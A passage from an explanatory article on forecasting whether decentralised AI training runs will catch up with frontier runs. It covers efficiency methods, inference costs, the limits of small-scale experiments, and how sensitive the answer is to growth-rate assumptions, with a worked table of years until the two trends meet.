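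Suppose a new method raises a scattered group's η from 0.4 to 0.6, so that its machines do 1.5 times as much useful work. A company that has run out of power at its main site uses the same method to add a second site of equal size, which nearly doubles its useful work. Someone who followed only the group would think that training was spreading, even though the group's useful computing had fallen by almost a quarter relative to the company's.

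Forecasters can also easily mistake chips in many places for chips with many owners. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier training run, even if they split it among several sites.

A method can also make one part of AI development cheaper and another more expensive. Reinforcement learning, for example, can turn an open base model into a reasoning model without another round of pretraining, and machines in different places can do most of the computation. But the resulting model is more expensive to run because it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Long inputs add to the cost, since a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens.

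Stanley compares a model that is cheap to run with a railway, which is expensive to build but relatively cheap to operate. If running the model also becomes expensive, a small developer may be able to train a good model but not afford to serve it. A forecast based on training costs would then suggest that AI development will spread, while one based on running costs would suggest that it will concentrate.

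Mixtures of experts need less computation but more memory. To predict whether they help small groups, forecasters have to know whether computation or memory limits those groups more, and the answer differs between a university with a server and a person with a gaming card.

### What small experiments miss

Most researchers test a new idea on small models because large tests are expensive. This works if the idea helps equally at every size, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the progress they could explain came from methods whose gains grow with scale.

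Forecasts based on published small experiments will tend to miss some of the methods that favour large developers. For example, a method might have a compute-equivalent gain of 0.9 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which means it needs 11 percent more computation than the old method. If the gain rises by half with every tenfold increase in computing, it reaches 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 10 at 10²⁴. A university lab testing the method at 10¹⁸ FLOP would see a slight loss and abandon it, while a company that could afford larger tests would find that it cuts computing costs by 90 percent.

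Small tests can also be too pessimistic about scattered training. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's penalty was more than three times as large for the smallest model that Charles and colleagues tested as for the largest. A forecaster who had only the result for the smallest model would have greatly overestimated the penalty for the largest. But a test with eight replicas is very weak evidence about a network with thousands, so the result for the largest model could be misleading as well.

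### How growth rates move the date

Even someone who understood every method would need to know how fast each side will grow. Epoch's figures put the largest decentralised runs about 1,000 times below the frontier in December 2025, with growth of about 20-fold a year against 5-fold. The time until they meet is

years = log(gap) ÷ log(decentralised growth ÷ frontier growth)

At these rates the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year, so it closes in log(1,000) ÷ log(4), or about 5 years. If decentralised growth falls from 20-fold to 10-fold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of only 2 each year and takes about 10 years to close. The table shows the time to close for other combinations of growth rates.

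| Decentralised growth per year | Frontier grows 4-fold | Frontier grows 5-fold | Frontier grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 14-fold | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10-fold | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| 7-fold | 12.3 | 20.5 | 44.8 |
| 5-fold | 31.0 | never | never |

The data can't reliably distinguish between these rows. Epoch AI reports a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which would be 14-fold a year if it took five years and 20-fold a year if it took about four and a half. Epoch gives five and a half years until the two trends meet, slightly longer than its rounded figures imply, and that difference is enough to determine whether they meet before or after the end of 2030.

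The record also moves in jumps, because only a few projects attempt very large runs. If the next record is ten times larger than the last and comes after 12 months, the growth rate is 10-fold a year. If the same run finishes six months late, the rate falls to 4.6-fold a year, and decentralised training would never catch up at that rate with a frontier that grows 5-fold a year.

Even with equal computation, the models wouldn't be equal. Epoch roughly estimates that training across 10,000 nodes takes six times as much computation for the same result. Making up for that would add 1.3 years at 20-fold growth and 2.6 years at 10-fold growth.

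The biggest uncertainty is whether the growth can last. For the trends to meet after five years, frontier runs would have to grow about 3,000-fold and decentralised runs about 3 million-fold. Epoch's comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest that decentralised runs have room to grow only 50- to 5,000-fold. If they grew 20-fold a year, frontier runs would still be about 160 times larger when decentralised runs reached the lower limit, and about 19 times larger when they reached the upper one. If decentralised runs then stopped growing while frontier runs continued to grow, the gap would widen again.

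Better chips or higher payments to machine owners could raise the limits on decentralised training, and a shortage of power or money could slow frontier training. How close decentralised training gets to the frontier therefore depends less on its recent growth rate than on how many suitable machines owners eventually contribute, which is much harder to extrapolate.
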